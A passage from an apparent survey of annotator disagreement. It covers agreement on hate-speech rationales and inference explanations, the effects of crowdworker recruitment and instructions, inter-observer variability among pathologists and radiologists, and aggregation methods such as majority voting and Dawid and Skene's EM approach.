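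The Brazilian experts agreed less on rationales than on labels, as one might expect, since a rationale takes many more decisions. But the HateXplain workers agreed slightly more on the words than on the labels. Slurs probably explain part of this, because a worker can see at once that a slur is the important word and still be unsure whether it makes the post hateful or merely offensive. Mathew and colleagues found that the three content words most common in the rationales for hateful posts occur in 30 percent of all hateful posts. For offensive posts, the figure is 47 percent.

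Muscato and colleagues list what three workers marked in a HateXplain post that attacks "idiot liberal progressives" over immigration:

| Annotator | Label | Marked words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | hateful | *illegal, immigration, islamic, liberal, progressives, globalists* |
| 2 | offensive | *immigration, islamic, culture, refugees, idiot, liberal, progressives, globalists* |
| 3 | hateful | *illegal, immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists* |

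Annotators 1 and 3 chose the same label, and the words they marked have an IoU of 0.83. Annotator 2 chose the milder label and was the only one to mark *idiot*, the plainest insult in the post. Annotator 2 still marked five of annotator 1's six words, and their IoU of 0.56 is well above the dataset average.

However, the comparison between 0.42 and 0.49 is flawed because Mathew and colleagues collected rationales only for posts that the majority had called hateful or offensive. That leaves out the 7,814 posts that most workers called normal and the 919 on which all three workers chose different labels. Excluding those 919 posts probably raises agreement on the rationales. The gap of 0.07 is therefore weak evidence that people agree more easily on words than on labels, though it is a good reason not to assume that they always agree less on rationales.

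Mathew and colleagues report an alpha of 0.46 for HateXplain right after explaining how three annotators labeled each post, so *Learning to Explain* (2026) is probably wrong to cite it as agreement on rationales. That paper also reports an alpha of 0.84 for the words that reveal the sentiment of a film review, and 0.64 for the words that decide whether a sentence is grammatical. Part of the difference must come from the task, since a word like "excellent" is obvious evidence of a good review. But a language model wrote these rationales, and two people checked them. They started from the same suggested words, and accepting a passable suggestion takes less effort than correcting it, so their agreement would probably have been lower on unmarked texts.

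### The same label for different reasons

Hong, Chen and colleagues point out in *LiTEx* that people may highlight the same words for different reasons, and that this disagreement becomes visible only when they also explain themselves in writing. Much of the research on written explanations uses natural language inference, a task in which annotators read a premise and a hypothesis and choose "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if it conflicts with it, or "neutral" if it does neither.

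*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorted such explanations into eight types of reasoning. "Absence of Mention", for example, means the premise does not supply the information, and "Inferential Knowledge" means the annotator drew an inference from background knowledge. The explanations came from two datasets. In LiveNLI, at least ten crowd workers judged each of 122 items, and in VariErr the same four people judged all 500 items. These annotators explained their own labels as they chose them, unlike some of the HateXplain workers, who had to justify a label someone else had picked.

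In one LiveNLI item, the premise describes an author who began with hunches about what can go wrong in agency management and what would count as evidence for or against them. The hypothesis is that the hunches weren't realistic. Two workers chose "contradiction" for different reasons. One argued that the author had given evidence, so the hunches were probably realistic, while the other wrote that nothing in the text described them as unrealistic. A third worker also pointed to what the text left out, but chose "neutral".

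Hong and colleagues measured both kinds of mismatch with conditional kappas, which are Cohen's kappas calculated on part of the data. Writing L for the label and T for the type of reasoning:

- κ(T | L) is agreement on the type of reasoning, using only the items on which two annotators chose the same label.
- κ(L | T) is agreement on the label, using only the items on which they gave the same type of reasoning.

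Suppose two annotators judge 100 items with these results:

| | Same type of reasoning | Different type |
|---|---|---|
| Same label | 50 | 25 |
| Different label | 5 | 20 |

The annotators chose the same label 75 times, and in 50 of those cases (67 percent) they also gave the same type of reasoning. They gave the same type of reasoning 55 times in all, so their labels matched in 91 percent of those cases. The conditional kappas correct both percentages for chance agreement.

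In both datasets, κ(L | T) was higher than κ(T | L). Annotators who reasoned the same way usually chose the same label, but those who chose the same label often reasoned differently. Hong and colleagues conclude that most of the variation arises in the reasoning rather than in the choice of label.

Some of this asymmetry comes from the categories themselves. There are eight types of reasoning but only three labels, and several types occur mostly with one label. For instance, most "Absence of Mention" explanations accompany the "neutral" label. Knowing the type therefore narrows down the label much more than knowing the label narrows down the type.

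Even when all four annotators chose the same label, they often gave different types of reasons. Two explanations shared a type in 76 percent of pairs in VariErr and 62 percent in LiveNLI, where Hong and colleagues used the four workers with the most items in common. In LiveNLI, the share was still 54 percent when the four workers had spread their votes over all three labels, so researchers could infer little about agreement on the reason from agreement on the label. Some of the mismatches must be sorting errors, because one person categorized all the explanations. A second person categorized a sample of 100 explanations from each dataset, and the two agreed with a kappa of 0.83 for LiveNLI and 0.79 for VariErr.

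An annotator can also keep the same label but change the reason for it. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) started from 225 hypotheses about photographs, each with a caption as its premise and "neutral" as its original label. Five annotators judged each hypothesis against its caption and later against the photograph. Each time they gave a label, an explanation and a confidence rating from 1 to 6.

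Riedler and colleagues looked at explanations only for the 170 hypotheses on which the disagreement had shifted between caption and photograph. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is zero when everyone chooses the same label and rises as the votes spread more evenly. Entropy fell for 63 hypotheses, rose for 85, and stayed the same for 22 even though the votes had moved to different labels. They left out 27 hypotheses on which all five annotators had switched together from one label to another, and 28 on which the distribution of labels had not changed.

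With five annotators each, the 170 hypotheses gave 850 pairs of explanations:

| Between caption and photograph | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Label and reason both changed | 414 |
| Label and reason both stayed the same | 234 |
| Label stayed the same, reason changed | 157 |
| Other, including explanations too brief to classify | 45 |

The reason changed in 157 (40 percent) of the 391 pairs where the label stayed the same and the reason was clear enough to compare. One author classified all the pairs. A second classified 101 of them and agreed with the first on 89 percent (kappa 0.74).

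For the 157 pairs, someone who recorded only the labels would have missed a change in the evidence behind them. The 40 percent is not a general rate, however, because the 28 hypotheses with unchanged label distributions probably included many annotators who kept both label and reason. Annotators who changed their reason were not necessarily inconsistent, because the photograph often showed something that the caption had left out, and a careful person should then cite it.

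The confidence ratings suggest that the annotators who disagreed were not just guessing. For the captions, average confidence was 5.39 when all five annotators agreed and still 4.67 when they split three to two. Confident people can be wrong, but asking these annotators to try harder would probably not remove much of their disagreement.

### Habits of individual annotators

If each annotator has a habitual way of justifying labels, the reference depends on whom the researchers recruited. Hong and colleagues found large differences between annotators' habits. One VariErr annotator used "Absence of Mention" reasons in 44 percent of explanations and inferential knowledge in 14 percent, while another used them in 28 and 30 percent, respectively. The four LiveNLI workers ranged from 16 to 54 percent in their use of inferential knowledge.

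Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, tested whether annotators' habits in explaining their labels are stable enough to identify them. They trained classifiers on half of the VariErr items to recognize which of the four annotators had written an explanation, then tested them on the other half, where random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. A classifier given the item, label and explanation together as one vector (a list of numbers) was right 41.9 percent of the time. Such a vector mostly encodes the item's subject, which is the same for all four annotators.

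To remove the subject, Chen and colleagues computed one vector u for the premise and hypothesis and another vector v for the label and explanation, both of length 1. They then subtracted the part of v that points in the same direction as u:

r = v − (v · u) u

Using r, rescaled to length 1, raised accuracy to 56.5 percent. Averaging these vectors over several explanations by the same person should tend to cancel out the remaining traces of particular items and reinforce the person's habits. With 50 explanations in each average, accuracy reached 96.4 percent.

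This is good evidence that the four annotators were not interchangeable, but weaker evidence that each had a stable view of what counts as a reason. The vectors included the label, and the annotators differed in how often they chose each one. One chose "neutral" for 59 percent of the items and another for 44 percent. Their writing styles also differed enough that simple features, such as length, negation and use of quotation, identified the right person from a single explanation 50.2 percent of the time. To check that these stylistic differences were not accidental, Chen and colleagues shuffled the four names within each item 5,000 times and found much smaller differences. But an annotator who writes long sentences can be easy to recognize without having distinctive ideas about evidence. The 96.4 percent is also not a precise estimate, since it comes from only four people and from averages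 that repeatedly reused the same explanations.

These experiments concern written explanations. If annotators are as habitual in choosing which words to highlight, replacing one annotator with another would consistently raise or lower a model's score, and adding more texts would not correct the shift.

### Recruitment and instructions

Researchers influence rationales through the people they recruit and the instructions they write. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, varied both on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They chose 100 film-review sentences and 100 multiple-choice questions about common sense, all with obvious correct answers. They gave three workers per text the correct answer and asked them to mark the words that supported it, so the label itself was not a source of disagreement.

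Chiang and Lee first varied the minimum approval rate they required of workers. A worker's approval rate is the share of their past tasks that clients had accepted. The instructions told workers to mark at least one word and warned that empty submissions would be rejected. Even so, about 17 percent of the submissions for the questions were empty when the minimum was 80 percent, compared with about 1.7 percent when it was 95 percent. Some submissions with marks were also worthless. At every approval level, some workers marked only the first word of the text, often an article, and others seemed to mark words at random. Some workers with the platform's "Master" qualification also did consistently poor work.

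HateXplain's workers also needed a 95 percent approval rate. Mathew and colleagues ran a pilot with 621 people and kept 253 of them. The pilot tested whether people could classify posts and identify the group under attack, but it did not test their highlighting, so it may have improved the labels more than the rationales.

For the experiments on instructions, Chiang and Lee picked reliable workers by hand after a trial task. They wrote seven versions of the instructions, and the table shows five of them with the average share of words that workers marked. Its last two columns show how well two methods of explaining a model, Gradient and Integrated Gradients, agreed with the workers on the film reviews.

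| Instruction | Marked in reviews | Marked in questions | Gradient, kappa | Integrated Gradients, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark words that support the answer | 36% | 32% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Mark words that are critical for predicting it | 29% | 43% | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Mark words whose removal would lower your confidence | 21% | 20% | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Vague instruction, with examples of single words | 36% | 33% | 0.42 | 0.37 |
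| Vague instruction, with examples of whole phrases | 45% | 38% | 0.41 | 0.34 |

When "critical" replaced "support" in the instructions, workers marked fewer words in the reviews but more in the questions, so the effect of a vague wording is hard to predict. Asking about removing words produced the shortest rationales in both datasets. Workers shown examples of whole phrases marked much longer rationales than those shown single words.

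Two sound rationales can fail to match just because they differ in length. For example, one worker, following the removal instruction, might mark 21 percent of the words in a review, while another, who has seen examples of whole phrases, marks 45 percent. Even if the longer rationale contains every word of the shorter one, their IoU is only 0.21/0.45, or about 0.47, which is below the 0.5 needed for a match in the ERASER benchmark.

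In the reviews, workers who received the removal instruction also agreed with each other more than any other group. This makes sense because they had a test to apply to each word and did not have to decide what "important" means. Adding examples to a vague instruction did not improve agreement, which surprised Chiang and Lee. Most of these patterns did not hold for the questions, where agreement was higher overall. Chiang and Lee suggest this is because the questions were shorter and people differ less in common sense than in their taste in films.

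The choice of instruction also changed which explanation method matched the workers more closely, even though the model and both methods stayed the same. Gradient scores a word by how strongly the model's output responds to a small change in it. Integrated Gradients adds up such responses along a path from a blank input to the real one. Integrated Gradients scored higher than Gradient (0.47 to 0.42) when compared with workers who received the removal instruction, but lower (0.34 to 0.41) when compared with those who had seen examples of whole phrases.

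The reversal might not be typical. It rests on 100 sentences, and for each sentence Chiang and Lee counted only the worker whose marks best matched the method's. On the question-answering task, Gradient scored between 0.55 and 0.61 and stayed far ahead of Integrated Gradients under all seven instructions, although the model answered fewer than half the questions correctly. Still, a researcher who compares two methods on a published dataset needs to know how its annotators decided which words to mark. Chiang and Lee looked for this information in ERASER's seven datasets, but could not find both the workers' qualifications and the detailed instructions for any of them.

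### Rating explanations instead of marking words

Researchers can avoid a fixed reference by asking people to rate a model's rationale. Raters can then accept any reasonable set of words, including words they would not have marked themselves. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) used ratings for the further reason that a human rationale justifies the correct label, while a model's rationale is supposed to explain the label the model predicted, which may be wrong.

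UNIREX is a method for training a model together with a component that selects its rationales. To evaluate it, Chan and colleagues had five people judge rationales for 50 film-review sentences. The rationales came from two versions of UNIREX, two competing methods and human annotators. All the rationales for a sentence were cut to the length of the human one, so that no method could gain by highlighting more. In one study, the raters saw a sentence and a rationale, guessed whether the model had predicted positive or negative sentiment, and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. In another, they also saw the model's prediction and rated how well the rationale fitted it on a five-point scale.

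One version of UNIREX did best among the automatic methods on both the guesses and the ratings of fit, and did slightly better than the human rationales on the guesses. But the raters agreed very little, with Fleiss' kappas of 0.25, 0.13 and 0.16. These are lower than any of the alphas for the hate-speech rationales, although the coefficients and tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

Krippendorff's alpha with graded distances would have suited the rating scales better, because Fleiss' kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as being as different as a 1 and a 5. That limitation does not explain the low agreement on the guesses, which had only two possible answers. Even the highest of the three kappas was 0.25.

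A rating also depends on what the rater considers good evidence. If Anna and Ben, the two annotators of the invented post about "vermin", rated a highlight of *people* and *vermin*, Anna would probably rate it higher, because it includes the insult but not the call to drive people out. When annotators mark words themselves, a researcher can see where they differ, but a 4 from Anna and a 2 from Ben wouldn't show this unless they also explained their ratings.

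The averages are still useful despite the low agreement. If all five people judged all 50 sentences, each method received 250 judgments of each kind, which is enough to tell a good method from a poor one. Those judgments are much weaker evidence for a small difference, such as the lead over the human rationales, which five other raters might well have reversed.

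## Disagreement among radiologists and pathologists

Radiologists and pathologists should provide a better reference for a model than the crowd workers who highlight words in online posts. Unlike those workers, they share years of training and written diagnostic criteria, and a later biopsy or operation can show whether a patient had the disease. On some diagnoses they agree almost perfectly. But they must judge both what a finding is and where in the image the evidence for it lies, and they can agree on one while disagreeing on the other. For example, two pathologists may both diagnose a cancer after outlining different ducts, or outline the same duct and diagnose it differently.

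### Diagnoses of breast biopsies

Pathologists place breast biopsies in four broad categories, although the tissue changes gradually from one to the next. Benign tissue without atypia contains no suspicious cells. In atypia, some cells look abnormal, but not enough to count as cancer. In ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), cancerous cells fill the milk ducts but have not broken through their walls. In invasive carcinoma, cancerous cells have broken through the duct walls.

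The Breast Pathology study (B-Path) tested how consistently pathologists apply these categories. Between 2011 and 2014, 115 pathologists from eight US states each diagnosed 60 of 240 slides, one per biopsy. The researchers compared these 6,900 diagnoses with the diagnoses a panel of three experts had agreed on.

| Panel's diagnosis | Pathologists gave the same diagnosis | A more severe one | A less severe one |
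|---|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 87% | 13% | – |
| Atypia | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| DCIS | 84% | 3% | 13% |
| Invasive carcinoma | 96% | – | 4% |

*Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* quotes an overall agreement of 75.3 percent, which describes none of these categories well. Pathologists almost always recognized invasive carcinoma but agreed with the panel on atypia less than half the time.

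Experience made a modest difference. Pathologists who read fewer than five breast cases a week agreed with the panel on 72 percent of slides, compared with 80 percent for those who read at least 20. The pathologists also had some sense of when they might be wrong, agreeing with the panel on 79 percent of the diagnoses they felt confident about and 60 percent of the others.

The experts on the panel disagreed too. Before they met, all three had independently given the same diagnosis for only 180 of the 240 slides. On the slides they eventually called atypia, their first diagnoses matched the final one 80 percent of the time, so a fifth of those first diagnoses would have counted as errors. For 17 slides, the experts had disagreed at first and the most common diagnosis among the 115 pathologists differed from the panel's. Using the pathologists' most common diagnosis for those slides instead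 hardly changed the results, so a few unusual decisions by the panel don't explain the low agreement on atypia.

### Where pathologists find the evidence

*Assessment of Machine Learning of Breast Pathology Structures for Automated Differentiation* (Mercan, Mehta and colleagues, 2019) describes how three experts also marked the evidence on digital versions of the 240 slides. Each expert marked one or more regions per slide. The three then met, in person and online, and agreed on 428 regions: 102 benign, 128 with atypia, 162 with DCIS and 36 with invasive carcinoma. That is almost 1.8 regions per slide, so the evidence often lay in more than one place. The experts tried to mark the smallest region possible, but some regions still contained benign ducts or milder abnormalities. A model that rightly ignored those ducts would therefore cover only part of the marked region.

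Nagarkar, Mercan and colleagues (2016), in *Region of Interest Identification and Diagnostic Agreement in Breast Pathology*, tested whether pathologists who look at the same place reach the same diagnosis. They used 180 digital slides from B-Path, excluding benign ones because these often had nothing specific to mark. Forty-four pathologists each diagnosed 39 to 50 slides and drew one rectangle on each, for a total of 1,972 diagnoses. The researchers measured overlap as the share of each rectangle that lay inside the region three experts had agreed on.

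Like Saliency Coverage, this measure doesn't penalize a pathologist for missing part of the experts' region. That is fair, because the experts could mark several areas of any size, while each pathologist had a single rectangle with a size limit. But a high score is easy to get when the experts' region is large, since a small rectangle anywhere inside it scores 100 percent.

Average overlap was 51 percent for atypia, 73 percent for DCIS and 93 percent for invasive carcinoma. Areas of invasive carcinoma were generally large, so the 93 percent probably overstates how closely pathologists agreed on the exact location.

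Pathologists were more likely to match the experts' diagnosis when overlap was higher. Median overlap was 89 percent when the diagnoses matched and 53 percent when they differed. Nagarkar and colleagues also divided overlap into five levels, from none to complete. Each higher level multiplied the odds of a matching diagnosis by 2.3 for invasive carcinoma, 1.6 for DCIS and only 1.2 for atypia. Finding the right place therefore helped least with atypia, the category on which pathologists disagree most. Many pathologists must have looked at the cells the experts had marked and classified them differently.

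These odds don't prove that finding the right place causes the right diagnosis. A slide with one obvious lesion will tend to produce both matching rectangles and matching diagnoses. Nagarkar and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics of slides and pathologists, but that may not remove this effect completely.

Even when a pathologist's rectangle lay completely outside the experts' region, the diagnoses matched in 40 percent of atypia cases, about half of DCIS cases and 75 percent of invasive cases. Nagarkar and colleagues suggest that the pathologist may have chosen tissue that the experts thought did not meet the criteria, that the experts may have left out tissue that did, or that the rectangle may not have supported the pathologist's final diagnosis. The software required a rectangle but did not check that it contained breast tissue. The figures can't distinguish careless rectangles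 from good evidence that the experts had left out. A model's attention map that fell completely outside the experts' region would score zero for overlap in either case.

### Disagreement about the same tissue

Pathologists also disagree when someone else has already chosen the tissue. Lung adenocarcinoma grows in several patterns, and the dominant one helps determine the tumor's grade. In *AI Algorithm for Lung Adenocarcinoma Pattern Quantification (PATQUANT)* (Wang, Lami and colleagues, 2025), 13 lung specialists from five countries named the dominant pattern in each of 283 preselected regions. Each specialist's average kappa with the other raters was between 0.32 and 0.46. In 45 regions (16 percent), no pattern had a majority, and some regions received four different answers. Because the specialists all judged the same regions, they didn't disagree because they had searched different parts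 of the slide. But they had to estimate which pattern covered the most tissue, so some of them may have recognized the same patterns and judged their areas differently.

Three of the specialists repeated the task nine months later with a model's color-coded map of the patterns and its estimate of how much of the region each one covered. Their agreement rose from 0.37–0.40 to 0.67–0.78. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a decrease in subjectivity. But all three saw the same suggestions, so their agreement would also have risen if they had deferred to a mistaken model. Evaluating that model against these revised answers would mean comparing it partly with its own suggestions.

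Cutoffs are another source of disagreement. Doctors use the protein PD-L1 to help decide which lung cancer patients should receive immunotherapy. Pathologists estimate the percentage of tumor cells that carry it and place the patient in one of three categories: below 1 percent, 1 to 49 percent, or 50 percent and above. Hondelink, Hüyük and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, had three specialists score 199 consecutive samples from routine practice. All three chose the same category for 124 samples (62 percent), and any two of them agreed 75 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa was 0.61.

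The percentages differed by only eight points on average. Two pathologists who estimate 48 and 52 percent put the patient in different treatment categories, but estimates of 5 and 45 percent count as agreement because they fall in the same category. A reference that kept the percentages, and not only the categories, would show which disagreements were narrow.

Some of this disagreement arises because the same person can judge the same case differently at different times. Hondelink and colleagues cite earlier research in which individual pathologists changed their PD-L1 assessment in 8 to 10 percent of cases. An hour of training did not improve agreement between them.

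### Chest X-rays, mammograms and lung scans

Radiologists face similar cutoffs when they grade how severe a disease is. In *Confidence-Aware Severity Assessment of Lung Disease from Chest X-Rays*, Zandehshahvar, van Assen and colleagues (2024) asked six radiologists and two residents to classify 1,208 X-rays of COVID-19 patients as normal, mild (disease in less than 25 percent of the worse lung), moderate (25 to 50 percent) or severe (more than 50 percent). The readers agreed unanimously on only 18 percent of the X-rays. For another 59 percent, their answers were at most one category apart. Answers ranging from normal to severe were rare and came mainly from poor images.

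Two other sets of X-rays in the same study had three readers each, who all agreed on 47 and 58 percent of the images. Those readers were not necessarily more reliable, because unanimity becomes less likely with each additional reader. Suppose each reader independently chooses an image's most common category with a probability of 0.8. Three readers would all choose it 51 percent of the time (0.8³), and eight readers only 17 percent (0.8⁸). Real readers are not independent, but unanimity rates from panels of different sizes are still not directly comparable.

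The COVID-19 patients were ill enough to need an X-ray, so their images may have been harder to grade than most. *Quantitative evaluation model of variable diagnosis for chest X-ray images* (Nakagawa, Ono and colleagues, 2024) used 1,000 randomly selected X-rays from a university's annual health checks. Two lung specialists looked for scoliosis, a sideways curve of the spine, and pleural thickening, a change in the lining of the lung. Their kappa was 0.79 for scoliosis and 0.60 for pleural thickening. Scoliosis is defined by the angle of the curve, but doctors often ignore slight thickening at the top of the lung. The specialists may therefore have seen the same thickening and disagreed about whether to report it.

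Nakagawa and colleagues thought this agreement was high enough to ignore the differences between the two specialists. That seems generous for pleural thickening. The original doctors had reported it in fewer than 5 percent of the program's X-rays, and kappa is close to F1 when a finding is rare, so a kappa of 0.60 would mean that each specialist also flagged roughly six in ten of the images the other had flagged.

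Radiologists can also disagree about where a cancer is. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024), two radiologists with more than 20 years of experience drew boxes around the cancers in 856 mammography cases. They knew that every case contained cancer and had pathology reports that named the affected breast, but they still disagreed about the location in 54 cases, or 6 percent. In one patient, one radiologist alone marked a certain region in the view from above, and the other alone marked a region in the oblique view.

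Six percent is probably a low estimate for ordinary screening, where radiologists don't know in advance that there is a cancer to find. It is also a poor measure of how well the boxes matched, because Jiang and colleagues counted any shared area as overlap, even if two boxes shared only a corner and had an IoU close to zero.

Radiologists reading lung scans can disagree about whether there is anything to outline. The Lung Image Database Consortium built a public collection of CT scans in which four radiologists marked nodules, small round growths that may be cancerous. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)* describes a test of the two-round marking process on 100 scans. In the first round, each radiologist marked the scans alone. In the second, each saw all four sets of marks and could revise their own, but did not have to agree with the others.

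The finished collection of 1,018 scans contains 2,669 lesions that at least one radiologist marked as nodules of 3 millimeters or more, but all four marked only 928 of them (35 percent) that way. Because the radiologists had already seen each other's marks, oversights should account for little of this disagreement. Some of it concerned size or type rather than location, since a radiologist could have noticed a lesion but judged it smaller than 3 millimeters or not a nodule.

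### Consensus meetings

The consortium kept its radiologists' disagreements, but many projects hold meetings to agree on a single reference. B-Path's experts used a modified Delphi procedure, judging cases alone first and then discussing those on which they differed. This took four full-day meetings, which they also used to plan the study and write teaching points.

One B-Path slide contained mostly DCIS, with one tiny area where the cancer had broken through the duct wall. Two of the three experts missed that area when they worked alone, but after discussing the slide at the meeting, all three agreed that the cancer was invasive. A majority vote would have kept the wrong diagnosis. The experts later ran out of time to discuss four of the digital slides that Nagarkar and colleagues used, so a majority vote decided those diagnoses.

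Meetings are less well suited to choosing evidence. *Robust ROI Detection in Whole Slide Images Guided by Pathologists' Viewing Patterns* describes a study of 240 skin biopsies for which three specialists spent six full days agreeing on diagnoses. A fourth then joined them to choose the one rectangle per case that best supported the diagnosis. A second area that supported the diagnosis equally well would be left out of the reference, whereas the experts in the breast study could keep several regions per slide.

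Researchers can also settle disagreements by a rule instead of discussion. *Region of interest (ROI) selection using vision transformer for automatic analysis* concerns HER2, a protein that affects breast cancer treatment, and counts a region as representative only if all three pathologists selected it. A poor region is therefore unlikely to enter the reference. But the rule treats a region that two pathologists chose the same as one that nobody chose, so a model loses points for selecting either. Statistical methods such as STAPLE, which estimates a single underlying outline from several imperfect ones, are meant to avoid such all-or-nothing rules.

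### Case selection and the cost of errors

B-Path's figures overstate how often pathologists disagree in routine practice. The researchers included many difficult slides to measure agreement on them precisely. Atypia made up 30 percent of the set, compared with 4 to 10 percent of breast biopsies in the United States. When the researchers later adjusted the results to the mix of diagnoses found in women aged 50 to 59, disagreement with the expert panel fell from about 25 percent to about 8 percent of slides, according to The ASCO Post, an oncology news outlet.

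*Should low-risk DCIS lose the cancer label?* summarizes a review by Segnan and colleagues that found a similar effect of case selection. The review compared how often pathologists in different studies diagnosed DCIS in lesions whose reference diagnosis was benign.

| How researchers selected the cases | Studies | Benign lesions diagnosed as DCIS |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive, random or stratified | 6 | 0–3.2% |
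| Enriched with certain diagnoses | 5 | 0–9.64% |
| Sent for a second opinion | 5 | 0–34.48% |

In *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology*, Gomes, Porto and colleagues (2014) compared the original reports on 610 cases sent for a second opinion with a specialist's review. The specialist confirmed only 31 of 74 diagnoses of atypical ductal hyperplasia. The kappa for that diagnosis was 0.44, compared with 0.68 for high-grade ductal carcinoma in situ. Doctors usually ask for a second opinion because they are unsure, so these cases are a poor guide to ordinary disagreement.

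Disagreement also has sources other than difficult cases. Experts disagreed about many of the consecutive PD-L1 samples and randomly selected health-check X-rays. Dutch pathology reports on 4,901 patients with DCIS also suggest disagreement in routine practice. In one laboratory, individual pathologists assigned between 15.4 and 76.9 percent of their cases to the middle grade, according to *Significant inter- and intra-laboratory variation in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ*. Chance must account for part of this range, because the pathologists graded different patients and the analysis included pathologists with as few as ten cases. The differences between pathologists were statistically significant in two of the eight laboratories. As with the annotators who explained their labels in characteristic ways, a reference based on one of these pathologists' grades could differ systematically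 from one based on a colleague's.

The adjusted 8 percent is an average over biopsies that are mostly benign and easy to classify, so it is of little use for a patient whose slide shows atypia. A model could likewise score well on a routine sample but be useless on the slides where pathologists most want help.

Neither figure accounts for how serious each disagreement is. B-Path's pathologists diagnosed DCIS in 17.1 percent of the cases that the panel called atypia, which could lead to unnecessary surgery, radiation or hormone therapy. Mistaking benign tissue for atypia would more likely lead to extra monitoring and worry. In the lung study, confusing the acinar and papillary patterns would not change the grade under the World Health Organization's system, which places both in grade 2. Researchers can give serious errors more weight when they calculate agreement, but then the result depends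 on a medical judgment about how serious each error is.

### Biopsies and outcomes as a check on experts

A later diagnosis can show that experts agreed and were wrong. Jiang and colleagues had radiologists review 729 breast cancers from an Australian screening program. Each woman had an earlier mammogram that two radiologists had reported as normal, so the original readers agreed on all 729 cases. The reviewers concluded that 24.8 percent of the cancers had been visible on the earlier images and the original readers had missed them.

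The biopsies prove that these women eventually had cancer, but not that a careful radiologist would have seen it earlier. The reviewers made that judgment knowing the later diagnosis, and a faint shadow is easier to notice once someone knows that a tumor grew there. The sample also contained only women whose cancer a later screening found, so the 24.8 percent is not the share of all cancers that screening misses.

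A second reader can still help detect cancers. Jiang and colleagues cite a study of 418,041 women in which individual radiologists detected 73 percent of cancers, while two readers with a consensus discussion detected 85 percent. This result is better evidence for consensus than a rise in agreement would be, because the researchers counted the cancers detected.

In pathology, an outcome may reveal the disease without showing who read the slide correctly. *Pathological underestimation and biomarkers concordance rates in breast cancer patients* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2022) reports on 735 patients whose needle biopsy had shown only DCIS. Surgery revealed that the biopsy had underestimated the disease in 392 of them (53.3 percent). A needle removes only a small amount of tissue and can miss the invasive part of a tumor, so many of the original pathologists may have described their samples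 correctly. If a model had diagnosed invasive carcinoma from one of those samples, surgery could have confirmed the diagnosis even though the slide contained no evidence for it.

Laboratory tests on the same tissue come closer to checking the slide itself. In *Variability in grading of ductal carcinoma in situ*, nine pathologists graded DCIS from 425 women as low, intermediate or high, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.50. In a subgroup of 106 women, all the cases that the majority graded below high had estrogen receptors, and 89 percent of those cases were negative for HER2. This suggests that the majority's grade reflects some real biology. The result doesn't help resolve disagreements between low and intermediate, because the comparison grouped those two grades together.

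Patient outcomes can also show that a category needs revision. Wang and colleagues examined survival in several groups of lung cancer patients and found that tumors dominated by the complex glandular pattern carried an intermediate risk, although one current grading system counts that pattern as high-risk. But their model identified the patterns for this analysis, so the survival data cannot show which of the 13 specialists classified the disputed regions correctly. The B-Path researchers likewise had no evidence that their panel's diagnoses predicted outcomes better than the diagnoses of the pathologists they judged against the panel.

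The regions that annotators mark are even harder to check. In the mammography study, pathology reports could confirm which breast contained the cancer, but two experienced radiologists who had read the reports still placed some of their boxes differently. On a biopsy slide, several ducts may show the same disease. If two pathologists diagnose DCIS from different ducts, surgery may confirm the diagnosis but cannot show which duct was the better evidence.

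## Estimating one hidden truth from annotators who disagree

Later tests can rarely show which evidence an annotator should have marked, so researchers who want a single reference usually compute it from the annotations. Most of their methods assume a latent truth, a correct annotation that nobody observes directly, and treat each person's marks as an imperfect copy of it.

### Majority voting

The simplest method keeps every word or pixel that more than half of the annotators marked. If three annotators are each right about a word with probability 0.8, and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 0.90. With five such annotators, it is 0.94.

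Shared mistakes reduce this gain. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters n correlated voters are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

Here γ is the correlation between any two annotators' errors. If it is 0.1, five annotators are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to about ten. Even with correlated errors, the majority of a large group still reaches the right answer as long as nothing its members share makes them more likely to be wrong than right. A group that had misread the instructions in the same way would fail that condition.

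Majority voting also counts every annotator equally. Some of the crowd workers in Chiang and Lee's experiments marked only the first word of a text, and two such workers would outvote one careful worker.

### Dawid and Skene's method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the true labels and each annotator's error rates together. Researchers could count each annotator's mistakes if they knew the true labels, and could work out which labels are probably true if they knew how often each annotator makes each kind of mistake. Dawid and Skene had patient records in mind, where the recorded answers contain errors and the true ones may be unavailable.

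The model gives every annotator a table of error rates, in which e_j(k, l) is the probability that annotator j chooses label l when the true label is k. One annotator might recognize nearly every hateful post but call half of the offensive ones normal. The calculation runs as follows:

1. Start from a provisional truth, such as each label's share of the votes on each item.
2. Treat those shares as probabilities, and use them to estimate how common each label is (f_k) and how often each annotator makes each mistake.
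3. Use these estimates to recalculate the label probabilities for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

If the annotators gave an item the labels l₁, l₂ and so on, the probability in step 3 that its true label is k is proportional to:

f_k × e₁(k, l₁) × e₂(k, l₂) × …

This is an instance of the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm. No round lowers the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the annotators' labels. The calculation can still stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

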